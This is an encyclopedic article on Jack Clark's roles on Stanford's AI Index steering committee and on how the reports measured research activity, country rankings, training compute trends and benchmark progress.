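# Jack Clark and the Stanford AI Index

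## How the AI Index began and which posts Clark held

The AI Index is a yearly public report from Stanford University that gathers data on artificial intelligence, covering research output, technical performance, investment, education, law and public opinion. The first edition came out in November 2017 and the ninth in April 2026. The Stanford project that produces the report is also called the AI Index, and a steering committee of academics and people from industry directs it.

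Jack Clark sat on that committee from the start. Clark, who is British, reported on technology for The Register and Bloomberg News before joining OpenAI in 2016. He became policy director there and left in 2020 to co-found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He also writes Import AI, a newsletter of AI news and analysis that includes short stories.

### AI100 and the launch in 2017

The AI Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-term study at Stanford that Eric Horvitz, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and his wife, Mary Horvitz, defined and endowed in 2014. Its first report, in the autumn of 2016, tried to anticipate how AI would affect city life by 2030. A standing committee of researchers with a rotating chair oversees the study. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues,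 2024) lists Vincent Conitzer as chair, Sheila McIlraith as chair-elect and Peter Stone as past chair.

AI100's reviews come out years apart, and the people running the study wanted to supplement them with "a more continuous set of collected metrics," as Russ Altman, then its faculty director, explained in Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*. AI100 provided seed funding, and Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Toutiao also contributed.

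Yoav Shoham, a Stanford professor emeritus of computer science, came up with the idea for the AI Index. He formed and chaired a steering committee with Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International, Erik Brynjolfsson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Clark, then at OpenAI. The committee hired Calvin LeGassick as project manager and launched the AI Index on 30 November 2017. MIT IDE, the MIT research group that Brynjolfsson directed, announced the launch and described the project as part of AI100.

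Shoham told Stanford News that people discussing AI were in many ways "flying blind", without the data to judge how much was going on. The launch announcement compared the AI Index to gross domestic product and the S&P 500, which track the American economy and stock market. A month later, in *Towards the AI Index*, Shoham (2017) argued that researchers owed the public a clear account of which parts of the field were advancing, and how fast. People were already arguing over whether AI would raise productivity and lengthen lives, or destroy jobs and concentrate wealth. Shoham expected them to go on disagreeing because so much was unknown, so he wanted an open, not-for-profit source of facts to anchor the debate. He was the article's only author, so this early statement of purpose can't be attributed to Clark.

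The first edition had at least 18 measures of activity, from course enrolment and job openings to media mentions, plus technical assessments of how close AI systems had come to human performance. Some of the vocabulary needs explaining:

- **Bibliometrics** is the counting of papers, authors and citations to gauge how much research is going on, and where.
- A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare one AI system with another, or this year's best system with last year's.
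- **Training compute**, which later editions follow, is the total number of calculations that go into training an AI system.

Shoham acknowledged at the launch that the first edition relied heavily on American data and needed a wider range of perspectives. By December 2018 the committee had grown to nine members, including James Manyika of the McKinsey Global Institute, Terah Lyons of the Partnership on AI and Barbara Grosz of Harvard.

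### The move to Stanford HAI

The project also changed homes within Stanford during its first year. In December 2018, Shoham, Perrault and colleagues (2018) asked readers to cite *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* as a publication of the university's "Human-Centered AI Initiative". The AI Index is now housed in the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI), which dates its own establishment to 2019, after the project's move (Stanford HAI, 2026).

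*The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019) described the AI Index as an independent initiative at Stanford HAI that "was conceived within" AI100. Later editions repeat this almost word for word. Some people have been involved in both AI100 and the AI Index, including Altman, who spoke for AI100 at the launch and joined the AI Index steering committee in January 2026.

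### Clark's title in each edition

Clark was an ordinary member of the committee under Shoham for the first three editions. In December 2019 Perrault was report coordinator and was listed as first author, but Shoham was still chair.

No edition appeared in 2020. When Stanford HAI published the *2021 AI Index Report* in March 2021, Clark and Perrault headed the committee as "co-directors". They kept that title in the 2022, 2023 and 2024 editions of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report*. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* lists Perrault and Yolanda Gil, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, as co-directors, and Clark as a member again. He was still a member in April 2026, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*.

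"Co-director" and "co-chair" are two names for the same post. The reports used "co-director" through 2025, while Stanford HAI's web pages mostly use "co-chair". Gil and Perrault signed the 2026 edition as co-chairs.

| Edition | Published | Head of the committee | Clark's title | Clark's affiliation | Committee size | Staff lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Nov 2017 | Shoham | Member | OpenAI | 4 | Calvin LeGassick |
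| 2018 | Dec 2018 | Shoham | Member | OpenAI | 9 | Zoe Bauer |
| 2019 | Dec 2019 | Shoham | Member | OpenAI | 9 | Saurabh Mishra |
| 2021 | Mar 2021 | Clark and Perrault | Co-director | OECD, GPAI | 11 | Daniel Zhang |
| 2022 | Mar 2022 | Clark and Perrault | Co-director | Anthropic, OECD | 9 | Daniel Zhang |
| 2023 | Apr 2023 | Clark and Perrault | Co-director | Anthropic, OECD | 11 | Nestor Maslej |
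| 2024 | Apr 2024 | Clark and Perrault | Co-director | Anthropic, OECD | 11 | Nestor Maslej |
| 2025 | 2025 | Gil and Perrault | Member | Anthropic, OECD | 12 | Nestor Maslej |
| 2026 | Apr 2026 | Gil and Perrault | Member | Anthropic, OECD | 18 | Sha Sajadieh |

Clark has co-chaired a working group on classifying AI systems for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and has served as an expert for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). The AI Index's staff leads began as project managers, and since 2019 their titles have included "editor in chief".

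The date Clark became co-chair is less certain than the table suggests. Stanford HAI's *People of AI Index*, a web page listing the project's committee and staff, lists him as a founding member in 2017 and co-chair from 2019 to 2024. That conflicts with the December 2019 report, which lists Shoham as chair and Clark as an ordinary member. Both can be right only if Shoham handed over in the last weeks of 2019, after the report came out. The report is better evidence of who held which post in December 2019, because Stanford HAI compiled its list of Clark's posts years later. Together, the two records support a handover between the December 2019 report and March 2021.

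Clark was a founding member and later a co-chair. Calling him a "founding co-chair" merges two posts he held at different times. "Founding director" is a different title and belongs to Shoham. The 2021, 2022 and 2023 reports list him under it, when Clark and Perrault were running the committee.

### What Clark did as co-chair

Clark's job included presenting the results. On 31 March 2021, four weeks after that year's edition came out, he presented its main findings in an hour-long Stanford seminar, according to Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Jack Clark* (2021). He presented the next edition online on 30 March 2022, two weeks after its release, as announced in Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Jack Clark on the 2022 AI Index Report* (2022). For the 2023 edition, Stanford HAI billed Perrault as the speaker instead.

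Clark also spoke for the project in its publicity. When Stanford HAI (2022) announced the 2022 edition, it quoted him as co-chair saying that in 2021 AI "went from an emerging technology to a mature technology", with both good and bad effects. This is one of the few statements about the findings attributed to him alone.

Clark and Perrault together signed the letter at the front of each report from 2022 to 2024. In 2022 they wrote that ethical problems were becoming more prominent as companies put AI systems to wide use, and that much of the research on AI ethics dealt only with English-language systems and data. They also wrote that private investment rose 103%, from $46 billion in 2020 to $96.5 billion in 2021. The 2021 figure appears to be a mistake, since the summary of findings on the next page gives $93.5 billion, which matches a 103% rise.

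In their 2023 letter, Clark and Perrault urged readers to ask who was deploying AI, since a small set of private companies increasingly defined the field. Clark was by then at one such company. In 2024 they sketched two possible futures. In one, the technology keeps improving and spreads, with large consequences for productivity and employment. In the other, its limitations hold back adoption. They expected governments to be increasingly concerned either way. The letters don't indicate who wrote which sentences, so they are evidence only of what both men were willing to sign.

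In 2022, Stanford HAI began crediting committee members and staff by chapter in the acknowledgements. Clark is credited in all five chapters of the 2022 edition and all eight of the 2023 edition. In 2024 he is credited in only two of nine, the chapters on technical performance and responsible AI, while Perrault is credited in every chapter. Clark has no credits in 2026. The credits cover "data, analysis, advice, and expert commentary", so each could reflect weeks of analysis or a few comments on a draft. Still, the fall from eight chapters to two came while Clark was co-chair, which suggests that his involvement in the chapters had narrowed before he gave up the post.

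### How Clark withdrew

Clark left in two steps, about two years apart. He stepped down as co-chair between the April 2024 and 2025 editions, and according to Stanford HAI's list of people, his term ended in 2024. Gil replaced him as co-chair alongside Perrault.

On 20 January 2026, Stanford HAI named Clark among the committee's continuing members when it announced six new members and thanked two departing ones, Katrina Ligett and John Etchemendy. The April 2026 report also lists him as a member. By November 2026, Stanford HAI had moved him to a separate heading, "Emeritus", where his is the only name.

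In November 2026 the project's landing page, Stanford HAI's *AI Index*, still listed Clark as a member of the committee. This part of the page was evidently out of date, because it also listed Gil as "chair-elect", although she had been one of the two heads since the 2025 edition.

Stanford HAI gave no reason for either step in the reports, in its January 2026 announcement or in its list of people.

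Of the four people who launched the AI Index in 2017, Shoham and Brynjolfsson are still on the committee, while Clark and Perrault have left. The November 2026 list has Silvio Savarese, chief scientist of Salesforce's research arm, and Gil as co-chairs.

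## What the annual reports measured and how

### How the staff make an edition

Most of the data in an AI Index report comes from other organisations. For the 2019 edition, Perrault and colleagues took counts of research papers from the publisher Elsevier, hiring figures from LinkedIn, job advertisements from Burning Glass Technologies, investment totals from the data company Quid and figures on doctorates from the Computing Research Association. The consultancy McKinsey supplied its survey of how large companies use AI. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI thanked seven organisations for data, including LinkedIn, Quid and McKinsey again, as well as the code-hosting site GitHub and Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable AI models.

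The staff collect their own figures when nobody else has them. In 2020 they surveyed leading universities about their teaching and found that the number of undergraduate courses on building or deploying a practical AI model had increased by 102.9% in four academic years, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021). They also count national AI strategies, laws on AI and mentions of AI in legislatures.

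The staff turn all this into charts, then put the charts and raw data online for anyone to reuse. An appendix sets out sources and methods. Readers need the appendix because the figures often depend on who did the counting. For example, the highlights of the 2019 edition give two figures for AI's share of American job advertisements that year, 1.32% and 0.8%, without explaining the difference.

### The four parts of the first report

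The first edition, Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), had four main parts. "Volume of activity" covered measures such as conference attendance and venture capital investment in startups. "Technical performance" covered how well AI systems did tasks such as interpreting images and proving theorems. The committee compared trends with one another in "derivative measures". The last part listed tasks on which AI systems had approached or passed human performance, and discussed why comparisons with humans are difficult.

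Nearly all the activity figures had risen. The number of AI papers published each year had grown more than ninefold since 1996. Since 2000, the number of active American startups developing AI had grown 14-fold, and annual venture investment in them had grown sixfold. If the last two figures cover the same firms, average annual venture investment per startup had fallen to less than half its 2000 level.

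A year later, Stanford HAI's *The 2018 AI Index Report* (2018) reported a smaller rise in papers, eightfold between 1996 and 2017. AI research had not shrunk, so the database or the method of identifying AI papers had probably changed. The 2018 edition used two methods, a search for "artificial intelligence" and an Elsevier keyword system.

### One number for the whole field

The derivative measures included an experiment, the AI Vibrancy Index, which was meant to express the liveliness of the field as a single number. It combined AI papers published (P), enrolment in AI courses at Stanford (E) and venture investment in AI startups (I). The committee divided each series by its own value in 2000, so that all three began at 1, and took the average:

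V(t) = [P(t)/P(2000) + E(t)/E(2000) + I(t)/I(2000)] ÷ 3

The numbers below are invented, with each year's multiple of the 2000 value in brackets.

| | 2000 | Year A | Year B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,000 (1) | 4,000 (4) | 3,000 (3) |
| Students enrolled | 100 (1) | 500 (5) | 1,000 (10) |
| Venture investment | $100m (1) | $600m (6) | $200m (2) |
| Vibrancy Index | 1 | 5 | 5 |

If Year B follows Year A, investment falls by two-thirds and research output by a quarter, but the index stays the same because a large increase in students at one university offsets both declines. The index weights the three series equally, but this doesn't make equal changes in the world count equally. In this example, 100 extra students at Stanford add as much to the index as 1,000 extra papers worldwide. A series that starts from a low base can dominate the others.

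The choice of starting year matters for the same reason. If investment in 2000 had been $50 million instead of $100 million, with everything else in the table unchanged, Year A would score 7 and Year B about 5.7 instead of tying. Stanford HAI called the index exploratory, and it appeared again in the 2018 edition.

### From the field to a ranking of countries

In 2019 the project reused the word "vibrancy" for a different purpose, in the Global AI Vibrancy Tool. This interactive website compared countries on 34 measures and let readers choose which ones counted. Perrault and colleagues thought a single ranking was tempting but misleading because countries had different strengths: Finland in AI education, India in AI skills, and Israel in private investment per head.

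Shoham told VentureBeat (2019) that adding up "a bunch of numbers" and declaring the United States first and China second would distort the picture, because there were so many dimensions to consider. He thought a ranking might eventually be a good idea but was "way premature". The 2021 version of the tool covered 26 countries and used 22 indicators, fewer than before.

Maguire (2020), in *The Artificial Intelligence Index*, interviewed Clark in January 2020 about the 2019 edition. Clark said he was surprised by how equal the leading countries were, and that the United States and China were "much closer to peers as AI research entities" than many people assumed. He complained of hearing in Washington that the Chinese could only steal ideas, and he thought anyone who read the papers could see that this was wrong.

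The 2019 data supported Clark on the quantity of research. By that edition's count, China had overtaken the United States in journal and conference papers in 2006. But American papers still had about 50% more citation impact, and Clark acknowledged that Chinese papers were of slightly lower quality on average. He also thought the two countries were investing about equally aggressively, but Stanford HAI later put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) notes that this comparison leaves out China's state-run investment funds, which put an estimated $912 billion into all industries between 2000 and 2023.

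In November 2024 the project published an overall ranking after all. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, compared 36 countries on 42 indicators, which they sorted into eight "pillars" such as research, the economy and infrastructure. They worked out each country's score in three steps:

1. On each indicator, the country with the lowest value gets 0 and the country with the highest gets 100. The others fall in between, by the formula (value − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest) × 100.
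2. A weighted average of the indicators in a pillar gives the pillar's score.
3. A weighted average of the eight pillars gives the country's overall score.

Every score is therefore relative to the leader. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the top country attracts $100 billion of investment and the bottom country attracts none. A country with $10 billion scores 10. If the leader's total then doubles and the other countries' totals stay the same, that country's score drops to 5.

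Four senior members of the AI Index team each chose a set of weights, and the median of their choices became the default. Stanford HAI's *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* describes the defaults as the team's own assessment, and readers can change the weights with sliders. Where a country had no figure for an indicator, the authors filled in the median of all countries for that year.

Stanford HAI's *United States, China, and United Kingdom Lead the Global AI Ranking* put the United States first for 2023 with 70.06, followed by China with 40.17 and the United Kingdom with 27.21. India and the United Arab Emirates completed the top five. The paper's seven authors included Shoham but not Clark. Shoham had said in 2019 that a ranking might come in time, so he wasn't contradicting himself, but his warning about distortion applies to this ranking too.

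The next release, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), added data for 2024 and trimmed the list of indicators. The United States now scored 78.6 and China 36.95, according to NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China*. Eastern Eye's *India ranks third in Stanford's Global AI rankings* reported that India had risen from seventh place in 2023 to third in 2024, and the United Kingdom from sixth to fifth. But the previous year's release had ranked India fourth and the United Kingdom third for 2023, so the change in method had lowered both countries by three places. Measured from their original 2023 ranks, India rose one place and the United Kingdom fell two.

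### What the critics found missing

In 2018 the committee attributed the first report's acknowledged American bias to a shortage of partners abroad. It began to correct the bias by adding data such as country-level figures for conference attendance and robot installations. The new data showed that 83% of the AI papers published in 2017 came from outside the United States, with Europe producing 28% and China 25%. The 2018 report also introduced a survey of government initiatives, though only for the United States, China and Europe.

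Barbara Grosz of Harvard wrote in the 2017 report's forum of expert commentary that the report missed AI's effects on people. By December 2018 she was on the steering committee.

Later editions partly addressed her objection. The 2019 edition had three times as many datasets as its predecessor and a chapter on "societal considerations". It also drew on McKinsey's survey, in which 58% of large companies said they had adopted AI but only 13% were acting on risks to equity and fairness. In 2020 the staff asked more than 140 readers what to improve, and their main requests included data on diversity and ethics. The 2021 edition gave each subject a chapter and expanded coverage of national AI strategies, which more than 30 countries and regions had published since Canada produced the first in 2017.

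The diversity chapter had hard numbers. For example, women made up 16% of tenure-track computer science faculty at the universities that answered the staff's survey. The ethics data was weaker. The staff counted conference papers with ethics-related words in their titles, which measures researchers' interest in ethics but gives little evidence of whether AI had helped or harmed anyone. Stanford HAI acknowledged that the field had no good benchmarks for connecting debates about ethics to the technology itself. The AI Index also had little data on jobs. Clark told Maguire this was because "getting this data is very hard".

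Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia gave a similar warning in the 2017 report, that the data easiest to collect may not be the most informative. The committee took the general point seriously. The 2018 report had a section called "What's Missing?", in which experts suggested additions, and in October 2019 the committee brought together more than 150 people for a workshop on measuring AI.

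The availability of data partly determined what the 2024 vibrancy tool measured and how much each subject counted. Fattorini and colleagues considered including the share of businesses that use AI, but the surveys covered too few countries. Opinion polls changed their questions from year to year, so the team used the volume and tone of social media posts instead. They asked national statistics offices for numbers of graduates, but some sent incomplete figures or never replied. The education pillar ended up counting AI degree programmes taught in English, and the United Kingdom came out ahead on education. The team considered education and responsible AI important, but gave both a lower weight because the data covered some countries better than others. They explained all of these choices openly.

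### Findings of the 2025 and 2026 editions

In the 2025 edition, industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% a year earlier, according to Stanford HAI, while academia still produced the largest share of the 100 most-cited publications. China accounted for 23.2% of all AI publications, but the United States contributed more of the most-cited ones. The 2026 edition reported that industry's share of notable models had passed 90% and that companies were disclosing less about them. It also found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the latest year alone.

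American private investment in AI rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $285.9 billion in 2025. Lynch put worldwide corporate investment at $581.7 billion, up 130% in a year. In McKinsey's surveys, the share of organisations using AI rose from 55% in 2023 to 78% in 2024, and the 2026 edition reported 88%.

The 2026 edition also had some of the employment data that Clark had missed. Studies found productivity gains of 14% to 26% in customer support and software development. Employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from 2024, while employment of older developers grew. Lynch concluded that disruption of the workforce "has moved from prediction to reality". The report itself stated more cautiously that productivity gains and job losses were appearing in many of the same fields. That is consistent with AI displacing junior staff but doesn't rule out other causes.

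The 2025 edition counted 59 AI-related regulations issued by American federal agencies in 2024, more than double the number in 2023. The number of AI-related laws passed by the states also more than doubled. The edition included the staff's figures for public spending on AI contracts in 2023, which put the United States first at $831 million and the United Kingdom second at $263 million. The other countries compared were all European, so the figures did not include China.

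The 2026 edition added a framework for analysing AI sovereignty, meaning a country's control over its own AI industry and infrastructure. More than half of the newly adopted national strategies came from developing countries. Japan, South Korea and Italy passed national AI laws in 2025, while the United States moved towards deregulation. Reported AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, though better reporting also raises such counts.

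The 2025 edition found that people around the world were losing confidence that AI companies protect personal data and that AI systems are unbiased. A year later, 59% of people in a global survey were optimistic about AI's benefits, up from 52%, but 52% said AI made them nervous, up two points. Among experts, 73% expected AI to have a good effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. In the United States, 31% of people trusted their government to regulate AI, the lowest share in any country surveyed.

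The reports covered education from the beginning, and by 2026 they included students' use of AI and school policies on it as well as courses and doctorates. More than 80% of American high school and college students used AI for schoolwork, but only half of middle and high schools had a policy on it, and just 6% of teachers called those policies clear.

The 2026 report was the first to have separate chapters on science and medicine. Doctors in several hospital systems reported spending up to 83% less time writing notes when AI drafted them. The evidence for most other clinical uses was thin. In a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI, nearly half tested the systems on exam-style questions, and only 5% used real clinical data.

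## Tracking computing power and capabilities

The first edition of the AI Index reported benchmark scores but not the computing power used to achieve them. The 2018 edition came closer, with a chart of how quickly researchers could train a neural network to classify pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. The fastest published time fell from 60 minutes in June 2017 to 3.7 minutes in November 2018, a 16-fold improvement. Better algorithms and investment in hardware and software both contributed. The chart didn't give the number of processors, so readers couldn't tell how much of the gain came from using more machines.

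Clark had written about this measure in his newsletter four months before the 2018 edition came out. In *Import AI 106*, Clark (2018) described how the Chinese company Tencent and Hong Kong Baptist University had trained a network on ImageNet in 6.6 minutes using 2,048 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Their result later became one of the five points on the AI Index's chart.

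In the same issue, Clark compared computers to telescopes, saying that a bigger one lets researchers see further because they can run experiments faster and at greater scale. He worried that the race to scale up would split research into "low compute" and "high compute" environments and widen the gap between universities and companies. The newsletter shows that he thought the measure mattered, but not that he proposed it to the committee.

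### Training compute in the 2019 edition

The AI Index first covered training compute in the technical chapter of its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*. The chapter reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Before 2012, it had doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at about that rate.

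In a year, a quantity that doubles every 3.4 months grows by a factor of 2^(12/3.4), or about 11.5, while one that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 2^(12/24), or about 1.4.

Both figures came from OpenAI, where Clark then worked. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) measured training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 10^20 operations. Like the kilowatt-hour, the unit is a rate multiplied by a time.

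Companies and universities seldom published the total, so OpenAI estimated it in one of two ways:

- **Counting operations.** Multiply the number of operations needed to process one training example by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. This works when a paper describes the network in enough detail.
- **Using GPU time.** Multiply the number of GPUs by their top speed, the days of training and the share of the top speed that they actually reached. OpenAI usually assumed a third.

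For AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier at the start of the chart, the first method gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days and the second gave 0.0058. Training compute grew about 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. That is roughly 18 doublings, which take just over five years at 3.4 months each.

OpenAI aimed for its estimates to be accurate to within a factor of two or three. If the estimate at one end of the chart were wrong by a factor of three, the doubling time would change by only about 0.3 months.

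The choice of systems matters more, because OpenAI picked well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time. The trend therefore describes the largest experiments, not necessarily the most important ones. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, used only 0.089 petaflop/s-days, slightly less than OpenAI's estimates for some of the image classifiers on its chart. OpenAI listed the transformer separately, among important results that had needed only modest compute.

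The data was also getting old. When the AI Index reported in December 2019 that compute "has been doubling every 3.4 months", the newest systems on OpenAI's chart dated from 2017.

Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and Danny Hernandez wrote OpenAI's original article, and the company thanked Clark and four others for their help. In November 2019 OpenAI published an addendum with older results going back to 1959, which are the source of the two-year doubling time. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) credits the addendum to Girish Sastry, Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The addendum suggested that governments consider increasing funding for academic AI research because some of it was becoming expensive. Clark had raised the same problem in his newsletter the year before.

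The AI Index published OpenAI's figures the month after the addendum. Clark was therefore both a member of the committee and an author of one of the findings it reported. The 2019 edition didn't credit chapters to individuals, so it is unclear who chose to include the measure.

### Training the same classifier faster

For the 2019 edition, the staff also changed how they measured training time. They used results from DAWNBench, a Stanford project that timed training on public cloud services, instead of collecting records from research papers. The target was 93% "top-5" accuracy on ImageNet, meaning the correct label had to be among the network's five best guesses for 93% of the pictures.

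Training time fell from about three hours in October 2017 to 88 seconds in July 2019, making training about 123 times faster. On average, the time halved about every three months. The AI Index described this 21-month period as a year and a half, which makes the improvement look slightly faster than it was.

A bigger problem is that the two times aren't strictly comparable. According to a note under the chart, the 88-second result came from a different contest, MLPerf, which used "top-1" accuracy, meaning it counted only the network's first guess. The figure of 123 is best read as "roughly a hundredfold".

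The cost of training fell too. In October 2017 the first entry in DAWNBench's cost ranking used $2,323 worth of cloud computing, and by September 2018 the cheapest used about $12. The charts of time and cost followed different systems. The $2,323 entry took more than 13 days to train, while the fastest entry in October 2017 took three hours. Perrault and colleagues wrote in their highlights that cost had "fallen similarly" over the same period as time, but the latest cost figure was ten months older than the 88-second result.

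The chapter also reports rapid improvement for text, though it was much smaller than for images. The time to train a system to answer questions about a passage of text fell from over seven hours to under 19 minutes between October 2017 and March 2019. The cost fell from $8 to 57 cents by December 2018.

A developer who can retrain a system in minutes can update it with new data whenever circumstances change. The AI Index treated training time as a sign of how mature AI infrastructure had become.

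### Why one measure rose while the other fell

One measure shows AI training becoming far more demanding and the other shows it becoming far quicker because they track different things. The AI Index recorded how fast anyone could train a system to a roughly constant accuracy on roughly the same task. OpenAI tracked the compute used in the largest experiments, and each new one could involve a bigger model doing a harder task.

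Falling costs can encourage larger experiments, because a laboratory can afford a bigger model on the same budget. Laboratories' budgets also changed. OpenAI thought computing use grew mainly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them, with better chips playing a smaller part.

Clark discussed both measures in his January 2020 interview with Maguire. He called the 3.4-month doubling time "bloody strange" and thought its implications were huge. He saw the faster training of image classifiers as engineers applying existing research to a well-understood, economically useful task, rather than as frontier research.

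Clark gave a different explanation for the growth in the largest training runs, saying that laboratories wanted to learn how systems behaved at the largest possible scale because that scale would be cheap within a few years. In his account, the two trends were connected because the largest experiments gave an early look at what many people would later be able to afford. This was his own interpretation as policy director of a company that ran such experiments. The technical chapter presented the trends separately and didn't include this argument.

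### Revising the 3.4-month figure

In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's data and argued that growth in training compute had stalled after 2018. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 used more training compute than any other model in 2020, but only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero had used in 2017. If Lyzhov was right, the trend had already ended when the AI Index published it.

Sevilla and colleagues collected a much larger set, of 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. They found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. They identified a separate group of very large models, which began with AlphaGo in late 2015 and used roughly 100 times as much compute as ordinary systems of the time. Compute in this group doubled about every ten months.

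They thought OpenAI had found a faster trend because it looked at few systems and assumed they all followed one line. A line from an ordinary system in 2012 to a giant one in 2017 includes the jump between the two groups, so it is steeper than the trend within either.

The six-month figure is better supported than the ten-month one. It is based on 72 systems, while the ten-month figure, for very large models, is based on 16 and has a 95% confidence interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months. The researchers first picked out the very large models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match, and they said they weren't confident that the two groups were distinct. They thanked Clark, among others.

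Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which used three times as much data as the previous study, put recent growth in training compute at four to five times a year. The estimate was about the same for all notable models, for the ten largest at any given time, and for the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Epoch AI couldn't rule out that growth had sped up.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
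|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5 times |
| Lyzhov | 2018–2020 | Over 2 years | Under 1.4 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary systems | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, very large models | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3 times |
| Epoch AI | Recent years | 5.2–6 months | 4–5 times |

Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months would multiply training compute by about 200,000, while the revised rate of four to five times a year would multiply it by between 1,000 and 3,000. The 2019 edition's broader finding has still held up, since the later long-run estimates are all well above the pace of Moore's law.

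More recent figures often describe the total supply of computing power. OpenAI had warned in 2018 against confusing this kind of total with the compute used to train one model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 AI chips. Six months later, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity in a year. A company can enlarge its training runs faster than the world's supply grows, for example by taking a bigger share of the chips, but not indefinitely. Epoch AI expected Anthropic and OpenAI to increase their shares over the next few years, and thought that scaling beyond that point would require an economic transformation.

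Measuring individual training runs has also become harder. Both of OpenAI's methods rely on companies publishing either the design of the network or the number of chips and the length of training. As companies disclose less about their models, estimates of training compute depend more on guesswork.

### Tracking capabilities by the best score

The AI Index tracked what AI systems could do with computing power mostly by recording the best published score on a benchmark each year. The first edition reported that the best error rate on ImageNet fell from 28.5% in 2010 to below 2.5% in 2017, compared with about 5% for humans.

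This method is simple and allows comparisons between years, but it tracks the leading system and doesn't show how well a typical one performs. The comparison with humans was also weaker than it looked, because "human performance" on ImageNet meant one person labelling images, according to a footnote in the 2019 edition.

The end of the ImageNet competition in 2017 also made it difficult to track progress continuously, because the organisers had scored systems on hidden test images. Shoham and colleagues carried on with results from research papers, which used a public set of images from 2012. Developers can check their systems against public images as often as they like, so good scores on them are less convincing than on hidden ones. The 2018 edition marked the two kinds of result separately on its chart.

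The first edition acknowledged that tracking only tasks with well-defined benchmarks could make progress look greater than it was. Researchers tend to create benchmarks for problems on which they expect some progress. The 2018 edition listed tasks on which AI had matched humans, such as chess and skin cancer classification, but warned that success on a narrow task does not show whether a system can handle others.

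### When benchmarks wear out

A benchmark stops being useful when the best systems get nearly everything right, because their scores are then too close to compare. Language benchmarks began to reach this point quickly in these years. GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, appeared in May 2018. By October, systems had closed about half the gap between the first published score and the non-expert human level, and in June 2019 they passed that level.

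GLUE's creators had already launched a harder replacement, SuperGLUE, in May 2019. Within five months Google's T5 model scored 88.9 on it, about one point below the human score, which came from paid online workers. Reading comprehension and school science tests followed a similar course:

| Benchmark | Task | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | Find the answer in a Wikipedia passage | 67 (Aug 2016) | 95 (May 2019) |
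| SQuAD 2.0 | The same, but some questions have no answer | 62 (May 2018) | 90 (June 2019) |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge, easy set | School science questions | 63% (Apr 2018) | 85.4% (Sept 2019) |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge, hard set | Questions that defeated two simple programs | 27% (Apr 2018) | 67.7% (Sept 2019) |

The second version of SQuAD was a response to rapid progress on the first. It added more than 50,000 questions that looked answerable but weren't, so systems also had to recognise when to give no answer. Scores rose 28 points on each version, which took 33 months on the first and only 13 on the second.

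Sam Bowman of New York University, whose group developed GLUE and SuperGLUE, told the AI Index that researchers were solving hard tests "just about as fast as we can dream them up", but insisted that nobody had solved language understanding in a satisfying way. A system may score well without understanding language, by exploiting statistical patterns in a test's questions. In Bowman's view, researchers could see clear weaknesses in their systems but had no fair way to quantify them.

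The AI Index tried several remedies. The 2019 edition included the Omniglot Challenge, which tests a single system on several tasks involving unfamiliar handwritten characters, such as recognising them, breaking them into parts and inventing new ones. Over three years, systems had improved notably at recognising a new character from one example, but less at the other four tasks. Omniglot's author, Brenden Lake, argued that no single number could capture progress of this kind. The chapter ended with open questions, including how to weigh the tasks in a broad benchmark and how to measure areas where AI was making no progress.

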